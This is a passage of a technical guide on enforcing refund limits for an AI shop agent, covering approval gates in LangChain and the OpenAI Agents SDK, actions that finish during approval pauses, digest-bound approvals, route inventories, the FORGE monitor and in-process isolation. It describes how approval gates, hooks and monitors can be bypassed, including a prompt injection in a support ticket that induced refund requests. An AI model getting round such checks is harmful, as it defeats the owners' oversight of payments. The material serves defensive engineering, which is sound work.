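According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the middleware automatically approves any tool missing from `interrupt_on`. A new store-credit tool would therefore run without review, so the shop still needs the policy hook that refuses unknown tools.

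The `when` function decides whether a call needs review. It runs again when the agent resumes, and if it then returns `False`, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. This is dangerous if the function depends on anything that can change during the pause. Suppose the shop required review of every refund once the day's total reached $800. At 11:50 p.m., with the total at $850, the model requests a $100 refund and the run pauses. The manager rejects it at 12:10 a.m., but the total reset to zero at midnight, so `when` returns `False` and the shop pays the refund. The function above avoids this because it reads only the refund amount.

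LangChain also lets reviewers edit a call or respond in place of the tool, but the configuration excludes both. The model receives the reviewer's response as a successful tool result, so if a manager responded "No, this looks like fraud", the model could treat the refund as complete. LangChain warns that large edits may lead the model to reconsider and run the tool several times.

In batched mode, LangChain matches decisions to calls by position. If the approval screen sorts refunds by amount and returns the decisions in that order, LangChain could apply the approval for a $250 refund to a $900 one. Per-call mode avoids this by giving each call its own identifier, but it can run a tool twice. If the application sends several decisions together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear to be pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools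 again. The application should check each decision before sending it or send them one at a time.

In the Agents SDK, the run records an approval request instead of executing the tool, and returns an `interruptions` list along with a state that can be stored. The application approves or rejects each item and resumes the run from that state. This also works for tools inside a nested agent. OpenAI notes that a person or a policy can make the decision, so the shop's code could approve a $150 refund and send a $900 one to the manager. OpenAI's sample code approves every item in a loop to show how the functions work, so a developer who copies it without adding a real decision will approve every request.

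### Actions that finish during the pause

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested what six agent frameworks do when someone pauses, cancels or times out a run. The tests used small workflows with no language model, and logged each simulated effect to show when and how often it happened. In the main test, an approval gate and an action ran side by side in the same step. A framework failed if the action finished while the run was waiting for approval.

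| Framework and version | Action finishes during the pause | Earlier effect repeats on resume | Effect happens after cancellation | Effect happens after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for Python 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a separate thread | No |
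| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool runs on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but the caller learns of the timeout only afterwards |

All five frameworks that can pause for approval before a tool runs failed the main test. CrewAI collects feedback only after the tool has run, so it had no approval step before the run to test.

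This happens because the gate pauses only its own branch of the work. In LangGraph, the neighboring action finishes before the application receives the approval request, so no reviewer can stop it in time. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before Khan's script rejected it.

Khan calls this a mismatch between what people expect and what the frameworks provide, and lets the maintainers decide whether it is a bug. The expectation is reasonable, since LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", not one branch of it.

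To find out which actions still run despite the pause, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight nodes, one approval gate and up to three effects. LangGraph runs a graph in rounds, and in each round it starts all the ready nodes together.

| Position of the effect | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same round as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later round | 0 of 331 |
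| After the gate, on the same path | 0 of 363 |

The reliable place for an effect is after the approval gate on the same path, because the effect then depends on the person's answer. An effect on a parallel branch in a later round also waits, but only because LangGraph starts no new rounds during the pause. A rejection wouldn't cancel that effect unless the developer had written code to do so.

Khan writes that none of the tested frameworks makes parallel effects wait for the approval gate. LangChain's batched middleware does make the calls in one reply wait, but Khan's LangGraph tests used `interrupt()` directly. Even with the middleware, if a graph runs two agents on parallel branches, pausing one agent's calls would not stop the other from acting.

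### How often models send such batches

A model that requests one action at a time never triggers this problem within a single reply. Khan wrote ten tasks and ran each 100 times per model to measure how often models request an action that needs approval together with at least one harmless look-up.

GPT-4o sent such a batch in 14% of the runs in which it called the sensitive tool, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%. DeepSeek V4-flash never did. The rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o sent the batch in 75% of runs on a clean-up task, and Claude sent it mainly on a transfer task.

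Khan then connected four models to a LangGraph workflow and ran three of the tasks that produced such batches most often. The sensitive action finished during the pause every time a model sent such a batch, which happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama for 56 and Claude for 26.

That figure depends on how Khan built the workflow, which put the approval on one branch and the action that needed it on another. If `issue_refund` itself had the approval setting, the same batch would hold the refund and run only the harmless look-ups. The 215 runs therefore show what happens when a gate is in the wrong place, but do not show that a gated tool runs without its approval.

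A batch of calls is dangerous for the shop when two of them change something, such as a refund and an email. Khan looked for such batches when running GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark written by other researchers. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 replies that contained a sensitive action also contained a look-up. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in nine of its 52 replies with sensitive actions, and Claude never did.

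This habit is weaker when a task calls for two separate actions, such as refunding a customer and writing to tell them. Khan gave GPT-4o five such tasks, including one to deploy software and notify colleagues, and it requested both actions together in all 500 runs. Tasks with several changes are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions require at least two changes in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

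An attacker can also encourage batching. When Khan put an instruction to issue a refund inside a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside look-ups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

There is little evidence yet of harm in practice. Khan found 13 public bug reports about failures of this general kind, but none described an action finishing while someone was deciding whether to allow it. The person may not have noticed. The frameworks don't enforce the models' habit, so a new model or a changed setting could end it. A developer can remove the problem within a single reply by running only the first tool call in each reply, as τ-bench's own agent does, though this makes look-ups slower.

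### Repeated effects, cancellation and timeouts

In both languages, LangGraph repeated an effect when it resumed, as documented. The other three frameworks Khan tested for repeats did not, because they record completed work. Moving the shop's agent from one of them to LangGraph could therefore make it pay a refund twice, even if the refund code stayed the same.

Placing effects after the pause does not prevent every repeat in LangGraph. Khan reported a fault in which a crash during saving can make LangGraph run a completed node again, and several other developers reproduced it on different computers. Khan compares three sources for the idempotency key that guards against such repeats:

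- **A name the developer chooses**, such as `refund:A-1041`, stays the same when the code runs again. If the customer later deserves a second partial refund on that order, the payment company would treat it as a repeat, so the name should identify the refund and not just the order.
- **A hash of the arguments** also stays the same, but two legitimate refunds of $50 on one order would share a key.
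- **The framework's identifier for the call**, already unsuitable because it changes when the model repeats a request, may also change when the code runs again.

A refund may still go through after the shop's staff press "stop" and get confirmation that the run has ended. Python can stop an asynchronous function while it is waiting for something, but cancelling a run doesn't stop a tool that is working on a separate thread. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code kept going after cancellation.

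A tool call can also take effect after a timeout, though two frameworks handled timeouts well. In LlamaIndex, no effect occurred after the deadline. The OpenAI Agents SDK, which allows timeouts only on asynchronous tools, stopped those tools cleanly. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the effect still happened. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout setting for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding code.

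The application should check a cancelled refund with the payment company, just as it checks one that timed out. Khan's own remedy, under which no effect happens until a separate process allows it, would also block a late payment from a cancelled run.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a platform that records each step of a long-running workflow so that it can recover from a crash. Temporal did not repeat a completed effect, but a neighboring action finished during an approval pause, and effects could follow a cancellation or timeout. This behavior does not contradict Temporal's documentation. A team that moved its agent to Temporal would still have to place its approval gates carefully.

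### Tying the approval to the exact refund

After the manager approves the $900 refund, the policy hook closest to the payment still calls `decide`, which returns "ask a person" again, so the hook needs proof of the approval. A flag such as `approved = True` would be unsafe because the arguments can change between the approval and the payment. In the earlier example, middleware that adds $25 for postage would turn an approved $900 refund into a $925 payment.

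*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that ties each confirmation to a SHA-256 digest of the complete tool call. A digest is a short value computed from data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different SHA-256 digest, so changing any argument cancels the approval. The study is about agents that put private data into tool arguments. Its small test covered only blocking and permitting calls, not confirmations, so the case for the digest rests on how it works rather than on a measured result.

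Mastra's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to a JavaScript agent framework, applies the same idea to a refund tool. Its hook blocks the call unless it finds an approval for the same tool name and arguments, and it deletes each approval after one use. The sample keeps approvals in memory and does not record whose they are, so an approval from one conversation could permit an identical refund in another. For production, Mastra recommends durable storage, with each approval limited to one user, run, tool call and policy version.

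For the shop, the procedure would be:

1. The application writes the tool name and arguments in a fixed order, computes the digest, and shows the manager those same values. It should not show a summary written by the model, which might describe the amount wrongly.
2. If the manager approves, the application stores the digest, the manager's name, the conversation, the call's identifier, the policy version, an expiry time and the refund's idempotency key. Neither the model nor any tool can write to this record.
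3. The application resumes the run.
4. Just before the payment, `decide` computes the digest again. It allows the refund only if the digest matches an unused approval, and in the same database step it marks the approval as used and adds $900 to the day's total.

If middleware has added the postage, the digest for $925 does not match and the hook refuses the payment. The shop should work out the postage before asking the manager. The approval lifts only the $200 limit, so `decide` would still refuse the refund if it took the day's total above $1,000.

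A retry after a network timeout would find the approval already used. `decide` should therefore apply its rule for repeated idempotency keys before it looks for an unused approval.

With this design, the resume value alone cannot authorize a payment. If a fault in the chat application sent "approve", the run would restart, but `decide` would find no approval and refuse the refund. For approvals that another system manages, LangChain similarly advises treating the resume value only as a sign that the person has returned and looking up the actual decision.

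If the shop uses the OpenAI Agents SDK, it should test that the installed version runs the tool guardrail after the approval. If the guardrail ran first, it would block the $900 refund before the manager could consider it.

A matching digest proves that the refund has not changed, but other facts may have changed during the pause. Overnight, a colleague might have refunded the same lamp by phone, or the manager might have lost the authority to approve refunds. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock and policies after a long pause and confirming that permission still stands. If a withdrawal of permission must take effect immediately, the permission check belongs where the payment happens. `decide` should therefore look up the order and the manager's authority again just before it allows the payment.

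## Checking that every route to an effect passes the hook

Some refunds, such as those from the shop's nightly script, never reach the hook, so it can't check them. The shop therefore needs to list every route to a refund and test each one.

### Working back from the payment key

Starting from the effect works better than starting from the agent's tool list, which leaves out scripts, staff pages and anything else that nobody thinks of as a tool. The payment company moves money only when a request carries a valid credential, so every route to a refund passes through something that can use one.

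1. List the keys and staff logins that can issue refunds, using the payment company's account settings.
2. Search configuration files, environment variables and the secret store for each key, and note which programs and people can read it.
3. In each of those programs, find the functions that send requests with the key.
4. Find the code that calls each function, then the code that calls that, until the trail reaches a tool, a web page or a scheduled job.
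5. For each path, write down the line where the hook runs. A path without such a line is a gap.
6. Add any shell, code runner or HTTP client that runs where the key is readable. Its source may never mention refunds, but it can still issue one.

Suppose the search finds the key in three programs: the agent's server, the nightly script and a staff refund page. On the agent's server, `issue_refund` and an older function for cancelled orders both call `pay`, which sends the request. That makes four paths, and a hook on `issue_refund` covers only one. Moving the check into `pay` would cover both paths on the server, but the script and the staff page would each still need their own check or a deliberate exemption.

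Reading the code can miss a caller, because a Python program can look up a function by a name it builds at runtime. A linter, which scans source code without running it, can still catch the obvious cases whenever the code changes. Khan's *Stop Means Stop* comes with a linter for checking mediation.

*Governed MCP* (2026) contains a completed inventory of this kind for a system that checks agents' tool calls in an operating-system kernel. A test program inside the system counted 59 paths from an agent to the system, and the kernel checked 43. Another ten needed no check because they only read data or reached no protected resource. The remaining six, including `fetch` and `send_msg`, reached resources unchecked. The paper names all six and withdraws an earlier claim of 123 paths with 100% coverage. Whether a read needs a check depends on the rule. Reading an order doesn't affect the refund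 limit, but it would matter for a rule about customers' privacy.

### Which hook covers which route

The table covers a setup in which the callback has `raise_error` set, the application passes the callback with each request, and the middleware check is last in the list. The first three hook columns describe LangChain, and the guardrail column describes the OpenAI Agents SDK.

| Route | Callback | Middleware | Wrapped tool | Tool guardrail | Approval gate | Remedy for the gaps |
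|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher runs `issue_refund` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Other code runs `issue_refund` directly | Only if attached to the tool | No | Yes | No | No | Check inside the function that pays |
| A sub-agent runs `issue_refund` | Yes | If that agent has it | Yes | Yes | OpenAI: yes. LangChain: if that agent has it | Create all agents with one function that adds the hook |
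| A tool added during the run | Yes | Yes, if the layer that adds it calls `handler` | No | Only if it has one | Only if configured | Refuse tools that have no rule |
| A tool on the provider's servers | No | No | No | No | OpenAI's hosted MCP only | Connect to the service from the shop's own process |
| A shell or HTTP tool | Command or address only | Command or address only | Command or address only | Not on OpenAI's built-in shell | Command or address only | Remove the tool or keep the key away from it |

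The callback column would be different for the OpenAI SDK because, according to Arcjet, its tool start and end events can only be used for observation.

LangChain's *Tools* describes a tool as a callable function, so any code that imports `issue_refund` can run it without going through middleware. According to OpenAI, an approval setting on a tool in its SDK still pauses the run after a handoff or inside a nested agent.

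LangChain middleware can add a tool during a run by offering it to the model in `wrap_model_call` and handling its execution in `wrap_tool_call`. LangChain raises an error if the tool was not registered in advance and `wrap_tool_call` does not handle it, according to *Are dynamic tool lists allowed when using create_agent?*, a thread on the company's forum. The error prevents some accidents, but the hook that handles the tool may be the same one that added it, and it may not contain the refund rule.

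The shop's agent can also gain tools without any change to the shop's code. LangChain's adapter for MCP servers fetches a server's list of tools and converts all of them. If the payment company added a store-credit tool to its server, the shop's agent could have it after the next restart. *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's actions into transactions, either rejects tools that lack a description of their effects or records them as violations, and only rejection is enough for refunds.

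A tool on the provider's servers matters only if it can use a payment credential. A hosted code interpreter normally can't, because it has no access to the shop's key, but a hosted MCP refund tool can. OpenAI's `require_approval` setting can hold calls to such a tool. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends local or private MCP when the developer's own code should control filtering or approvals. If the shop has to keep the hosted tool, the service behind it should check each refund.

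General tools are easy to add. A tools reference from the University of Virginia lists ready-made LangChain tools for shell commands and HTTP requests, and warns that the shell tool needs careful sandboxing. A hook on either tool receives a command or a web address. If a command runs a script that issues a refund, the command's text may not mention the refund, so both the hook and a person approving the command could miss it.

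LangChain also has headless tools, which run in the user's app, often a browser, while the agent's run is paused. A refund tool should not be headless unless the shop's server checks the refund again, because the customer controls the browser.

### FORGE: wrapping the dispatcher and the HTTP libraries

Adding a second check where requests leave the process lets a developer cover direct calls without finding every caller. FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, does this. It wraps the functions that dispatch tool calls in the agent frameworks LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit and Langroid, and the functions that send requests in `requests` and `httpx`, two widely used Python HTTP libraries. If the function for cancelled orders contacts the payment company through either library, FORGE checks the request even though no tool call led to it.

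For each tool call or HTTP request, FORGE works as follows.

1. The wrapper holds the action and sends its details to a monitor, along with a credential that identifies who is acting.
2. The monitor waits until its record includes every earlier message and tool result that may have influenced the action.
3. It evaluates the developer's rules, written in Datalog, a logic language for deriving conclusions from facts. A rule that denies the action overrides one that allows it, and a default applies if no rule matches.
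4. The wrapper then either runs the action or returns the reason for the refusal to the agent.

In the shop, one refund would reach the monitor twice, first as a tool call with an order and an amount and then as an HTTP request, so the daily total must include it only once.

The paper tests FORGE on several kinds of task. In the tasks involving secret files and AgentDojo attacks, the agent without FORGE already had a defense in its prompt.

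| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Secret file sent to an attacker, 5 trials per configuration | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 in each of three configurations |
| Unapproved requests for US drug-label data, 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark | 14.1% | 0.9% |
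| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed, same prompt defense | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The drug-label test is the most relevant to route coverage because its rule applies to HTTP requests. Several agents assessed drug risks together, and one of them needed a supervisor's approval before contacting the drug database. FORGE blocked 40 requests made before approval. The agents then obtained approval and retried, and all 15 final answers were correct.

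In the customer-service tests, FORGE refused something in 199 of 1,968 trials, and the agents still completed the task in 160 of those. It interfered more on AgentDojo, where the agent completed a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, as measured in the agent's own code.

AgentDojo counted 43 of 4,745 attacked runs as successful attacks despite FORGE. In 33 of them, FORGE had blocked every harmful call, but the benchmark counted the attempt. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involves no tool call. The shop's agent could similarly promise a customer $900 in writing without calling a tool, so an output guardrail should check for such promises.

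These results concern rules on routes that FORGE wraps. The experiments did not search for routes it misses, and the paper's formal guarantee assumes there are none. FORGE doesn't cover code that opens a raw network socket or communicates directly through standard input and output. It also doesn't cover other HTTP libraries until a developer wraps them, so the shop should find out which library the payment company's package uses.

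Other programs leave a larger gap. If a shell tool starts `curl`, a command-line program for web requests, the request bypasses the wrapped Python libraries. The nightly script also bypasses them unless the shop installs FORGE there too. A check on system calls can cover programs that Python wrappers miss.

### Refusing everything in a test environment

An inventory may not match the code, so the shop can test it by making the hook refuse every refund and then trying each route. If a refund still goes through, the hook doesn't block that route.

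The test needs a fake payment server that records each request, and a key that works only there. A provider's servers usually can't reach a fake server on a developer's machine, so the hosted MCP route needs the payment company's test account instead. In the code below, `ROUTES` contains one entry for each route in the inventory, and `attempt` runs a route, catches the refusal and waits for background work to finish.

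```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("route", ROUTES)
def test_hook_stops_route(route, payments):
    set_policy("allow everything")
    attempt(route)
    assert payments.count() == 1    # this route can issue a refund

    payments.reset()
    set_policy("refuse everything")
    attempt(route)
    assert payments.count() == 0    # the hook stops it
```

Without the first half of the test, a route with a misspelled order number would pass because it never reached the payment. For the same reason, the test should supply fixed tool calls rather than rely on a model, which might decline to request the refund. The test should also wait before the count, since Khan found that some tools finish their work after the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout.

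The test should cover retries, runs that resume after approval, and both synchronous and asynchronous runs, because the hook may behave differently in each. If the shop deliberately exempts the staff page, the test should list it as an exception, so that somebody has to edit the list to add another.

It matters where a test counts calls. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes a system for training agents in which a counter inside a shared function mistakenly combined calls from the agent's tool with calls from the code that graded its work. The researchers moved the counter to the two places where the agent made its calls and labeled each entry with its route. They then counted 788 calls on one route and none on the other. They accepted the zero because the number of turns stayed at its minimum and the time spent in tools was exactly zero, both of which were consistent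 with no calls.

The shop needs to count refunds at both the fake payment server and the call sites. The server counts every refund, whatever its source, and labels at the call sites identify the routes. If the server records five refunds and the labels account for only four, the inventory is missing a route. The OpenAI SDK's built-in tracing records tool calls and handoffs by default, so it can supply labels for the agent's side, but not for scripts outside the SDK.

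### Comparing permissions with payments in production

Tests cover the routes the shop knows about. In production, the shop can look for other routes by comparing the hook's log with the payment company's records, which the agent's process doesn't write. This comparison needs records of both decisions and outcomes, which OpenAI advises keeping for cybersecurity agents.

Suppose the payment company lists 1,000 refunds for a week, and the hook's log contains 988 permissions. If each permission covers one refund, at least 12 refunds had no permission. The true number may be higher, because some permissions may not have led to a refund.

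To find out, the shop matches the two lists by idempotency key. It finds 985 pairs, which leaves 15 refunds without a permission and three permissions without a refund.

| What the shop finds | Number | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The nightly script paid the refund | 9 | Add the check to the script |
| An employee issued it on the payment company's website | 4 | Record these approvals, or remove the employee's right to issue refunds there |
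| A retry used a new key and paid twice | 2 | Keep the same key for every attempt |
| The hook gave permission, but no refund followed | 3 | Confirm that the payment failed, then subtract it from the daily total |

The shop should also compare the order number and amount within each of the 985 pairs. This would catch an amount that changed after the check, as with the added postage, even though the number of refunds matched. Refunds made near the end of the week may appear in one list before the other, so the shop should wait a day or two before treating a missing one as a discrepancy.

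Comparing only final balances would miss more. FORGE's evaluation includes a retail customer-service benchmark that scores an agent mainly by the final state of the database. In 17 trials without FORGE, the agent opened product information before the customer had logged in, which the rules forbid, but 13 of those trials received full marks. Similarly, a wrongful refund that somebody later reversed would leave the shop's balance unchanged, so the comparison should include every payment and reversal.

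This comparison finds an unchecked refund only after the money has gone, so it can't prevent that loss. Running it every hour instead of every week limits how long a gap can go unnoticed.

### What 3,000 refunds without a discrepancy support

Suppose the shop fixes these gaps and then finds no discrepancies in its next 3,000 refund calls. If each call had the same independent chance *p* of missing the hook, the chance of finding none in *n* calls would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *n* = 3,000, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer.

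A rate of 0.1% would still mean ten unchecked refunds in every 10,000. The limit also holds only if calls keep using the same routes in roughly the same proportions. If 2,990 of the calls came through the dispatcher and ten through a sub-agent, the upper limit for the sub-agent alone would be about 26%. We couldn't calculate an upper limit for a shell tool that nobody used that month.

An attacker who has misled the model can steer it toward the rarest route, so a low average rate gives little protection. Whether a route passes the hook usually depends on how the developer connected it, so thousands of similar calls through the dispatcher test only one connection. The shop would learn more about the sub-agent's route from one refuse-everything test there. It should repeat these tests whenever it adds a tool, issues a new payment key or upgrades a framework.

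## Protecting the hook from code in the same process

The tests so far rely on the hook in memory still being the one the shop wrote. That is reasonable while the agent has only its three tools. Suppose a colleague then adds `run_python`, which lets the model write short programs to calculate partial refunds and runs them inside the agent's process. An injected instruction can now cause the model to run code with the same memory access as the hook.

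### What other code in the process can reach

Once the agent has started, the refund control consists of ordinary objects in memory:

- **The check**, `decide`, is a function.
- **The policy**, with its limits of $200 and $1,000, is data that this function reads.
- **The registration** is an entry in the agent's list of middleware or guardrails, which makes the framework call the check.

A Python module organizes code but does not protect it, because the interpreter does not restrict which modules can change an object. A leading underscore marks a name as private only by convention, and Python does not enforce it. JavaScript can hide a variable inside a function, but its modules normally share the language's built-in objects, so other code can alter the built-ins that a check uses to parse and compare its arguments.

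AEGIS and FORGE both work by changing functions in other libraries, and developers rely on the same ability when a test swaps the real payment function for a fake one. A language that allows this also lets other code undo an enforcement tool's changes.

The shop can still guard against a colleague's accidental changes by making the limits read-only, registering the hook in one place, refusing to start an agent that lacks it, and keeping the policy file under an account that the agent's process can't write to. These steps don't stop hostile code in the process, because that code can change the loaded copy of the limits and the start-up check as it can any other object.

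### Software fault isolation

A check can safely run in the same process as untrusted code, under strict conditions. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) wanted a database to run its users' extension functions without letting a faulty one corrupt the data. Separate processes would have protected the data, but a round trip between processes took about 205 microseconds on one of their machines, compared with 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary function call.

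Software fault isolation gives each untrusted module one area of memory for its code and another for its data. All addresses in an area begin with the same bits. A modified compiler inserts two instructions before every write or jump whose destination it cannot confirm before the module runs. The first clears the leading bits of the address, and the second sets them to the module's own.

Suppose addresses have four digits, the module's data is at addresses beginning with 3, and the refund limit is at 7040. If the module tries to write to 7040, the inserted instructions change the address to 0040 and then to 3040. The write goes to the module's own data, and the limit stays at $200.

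To keep the module from jumping past the inserted instructions, the compiler reserves some of the processor's registers for them, and every risky write or jump must take its address from a reserved register. When the program loads the module, a verifier checks these rules and rejects the module if it breaks any. The module can't call the operating system directly. Its requests go to trusted code in the same process, which decides whether each one is safe.

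This protection slowed a set of test programs by about 4% on average, and a call into an isolated module took about 1.1 microseconds. Isolation added 1.7% to 5.7% to the running time of four database queries that used extension functions. Wahbe and colleagues estimated that separate processes would have added 19% to 39%.

The version with a 4% average slowdown restricts writes and jumps but not reads. In the shop, the untrusted module couldn't change the refund limit, but it could read the payment key. Restricting reads as well raised the average slowdown to about 22% on one machine and 18% on the other.

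The original design suited processors with simple instructions and many registers. In *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, McCamant and Morrisett adapted the idea to the x86 processors found in most PCs. *Native Client* describes a system that used the technique to run untrusted machine code in a web browser.

### Inlined reference monitors

Software fault isolation protects memory. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, extended the method to other rules by inserting a whole reference monitor into the program being controlled. Their example rule is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The inserted code records in a variable whether the program has read a file. Before each instruction that sends a message, the code checks the variable and halts the program if it has read a file. The rewriting tool leaves out checks for instructions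 that can't affect whether the program follows the rule.

An inlined monitor holds only if the program cannot do any of the following:

1. change the monitor's variables, or other variables that the rule depends on
2. skip the inserted code
3. change its own code or bring in other code, for example by loading a library while it runs

Erlingsson and Schneider built one prototype for x86 machine code and one for Java. The x86 version met the conditions by adding a memory rule similar to Wahbe and colleagues' and relying on known patterns in one compiler's output. The Java version relied on type safety, the language's guarantee that a program uses each object only as its type allows. It also had to forbid loading new classes during a run and using reflection, which lets a program examine and operate on its own classes by name.

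Neither prototype seemed practical to its makers. x86 code contains no explicit "function call", let alone a "refund", so rule writers had to reconstruct such events from sequences of instructions. Java code retains more of this information, but Vanoverberghe and Piessens point out in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language* that intercepting every relevant event is not trivial in object-oriented languages either.

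Both techniques require someone to rewrite or verify the untrusted code before it runs. LangChain and OpenAI hooks don't do either to the code around them. Adding this step to ordinary Python would be difficult. Python libraries routinely use reflection and load modules at runtime, so a rewriter that met the third condition would break many of them.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even an intact monitor can't enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the current run so far, but not of later steps or other possible runs, so it can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if each violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it. Formally, for every run that breaks the rule, there is some number of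 steps *i* such that any run with the same first *i* steps also breaks it.

| Rule for the shop | Can a monitor enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $200 without approval | Yes | The payment itself breaks the rule |
| At most $1,000 in refunds a day | Yes | Once the total is $1,050, no later event makes that day compliant |
| The shop eventually pays every approved refund | No | However long the delay, the payment could still come |
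| The shop pays every approved refund within 24 hours | No | This is a safety property, but the monitor can't stop the clock |
| Replies reveal nothing about other customers' orders | No | This depends on what the reply would have been if those orders had been different |

In place of the last rule, the shop can enforce a stricter one that implies it, such as never letting the agent read another customer's order. The stricter rule may also block harmless work.

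Schneider's monitors stop the whole program, but the shop's hook refuses one call and lets the agent continue. Schneider found that allowing this response does not change which rules a monitor can enforce.

A monitor can therefore enforce both refund limits, but the proof assumes that nothing has tampered with the monitor. Schneider lists isolation as a separate requirement, which a design can meet by preventing the monitored program from writing to the monitor's state or rules. An ordinary in-process hook fails this requirement once `run_python` is available.

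### Python's restricted execution modules

Python once tried to provide this kind of isolation. Python's *Restricted Execution* describes a trusted supervisor that creates a "padded cell" and runs untrusted code inside it. The code could use only the functions and modules the supervisor supplied.

According to *rexec*, the manual for its main module, Python's cell allowed only listed modules but allowed every built-in function except three. The reasoning was that most built-in functions were harmless and that Python's developers would add any dangerous new one to the forbidden list. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of list.

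Kuchling reports in *Restricted Execution HOWTO* that nobody had ever audited `rexec` exhaustively or updated it after Python introduced new-style classes, a redesign of how Python objects work. In January 2003, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), disabled `rexec` and its companion module Bastion because they were not secure. The manual refers to "known and not readily fixable security holes" and suggests running untrusted code in a separate process. Python 3 dropped `rexec`.

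### What Python's audit hooks are for

Python has offered audit hooks since version 3.8. These are functions that the interpreter calls when a program does something sensitive, such as importing a module, opening a file, compiling code from text or connecting to a network address. If a hook raises an exception, the operation stops. The interface has no way to remove or replace a hook.

*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that introduced these hooks, explains why they are not a sandbox. Every earlier attempt to sandbox the standard Python interpreter had failed, because the features a sandbox must remove are ones Python itself needs. For example, Python can't import modules from source without the ability to compile text into code. If any of that ability remains, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower intended the hooks for detection, so that a security team could see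 what a Python program was doing.

In 2021, the organizers of a hacking contest built a challenge that used the hooks as a sandbox anyway, and Python's security team received several reports of problems as a result. Victor Stinner (2021), a Python developer, replied that the proposal explicitly excludes this use. Hostile code in the process can disable or bypass a hook added from Python. A program that relies on a hook for security should at least install it through Python's C interface before the interpreter starts, and should do without modules that can modify arbitrary memory.

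An audit hook can give the shop useful evidence. It could send a record to another machine whenever the agent's process connects to the payment company, and the shop could compare these records with the refund hook's decisions. The audit hook can't enforce the $200 limit, because an ordinary function call such as `pay(order_id, 900)` raises no audit event. The later network connection does raise one, but that event contains an address and no refund amount. The suggested events include changes to classes but not every change to ordinary data, so a clean log doesn't prove that the refund policy is unaltered.

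### Java's Security Manager

Java's Security Manager had a firmer foundation than `rexec`, because Java is type-safe and its designers built the checks into the standard library. The Security Manager dates from the first version of Java, when browsers downloaded small programs called applets. Before the library opened a file or a network connection, it called the Security Manager, which blocked applets and allowed local code. Java 1.2 replaced this division with permissions for each body of code.

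OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17, and it gives several reasons:

- **Permissions were all or nothing.** A developer who only wanted to restrict which files a program could read had to list permissions for everything else it did as well.
- **Permissions spread.** The Security Manager checked all the code that had led to an operation. If a library needed network access, the application calling it usually needed that permission too. Many developers gave up and granted every permission.
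- **The checks were slow**, so Java left them off by default.
- **Upkeep was expensive.** As the library grew, it came to contain hundreds of permission checks, and each new feature had to work with them.
- **Few applications used it**, and it could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness on an industry list from 2020.

Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* recommends containers, virtual machines or operating system restrictions instead. For programs that only need to intercept certain calls, Oracle suggests rewriting code as Java loads it, and gives a sample in which any call that would shut down the program throws an error instead. This is close to Erlingsson and Schneider's method, but Oracle offers it for intercepting calls, not for enforcing a security policy.

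Python's developers gave up on `rexec` because they could not make it secure, whereas Java's developers dropped the Security Manager mainly because they concluded it took too much effort for the little use it got. The effort is less of a concern for the shop, whose hook guards three tools rather than an entire standard library. The shop has the same problem as Python's developers, because its hook runs in a language that offers no isolation to build on.

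### Which tools put the hook within reach

A misled model can't alter the check if it can only emit structured calls, but it could if a tool runs code the model wrote in the same process as the check. The shop should therefore review each tool for any way that text from the model or a customer could end up running as code.

| Tool | Does outside text run as code in the process? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
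| `look_up_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` | No | Keep treating arguments as data |
| `run_python` | Yes | Remove it, or run it in a separate process that has no payment key |
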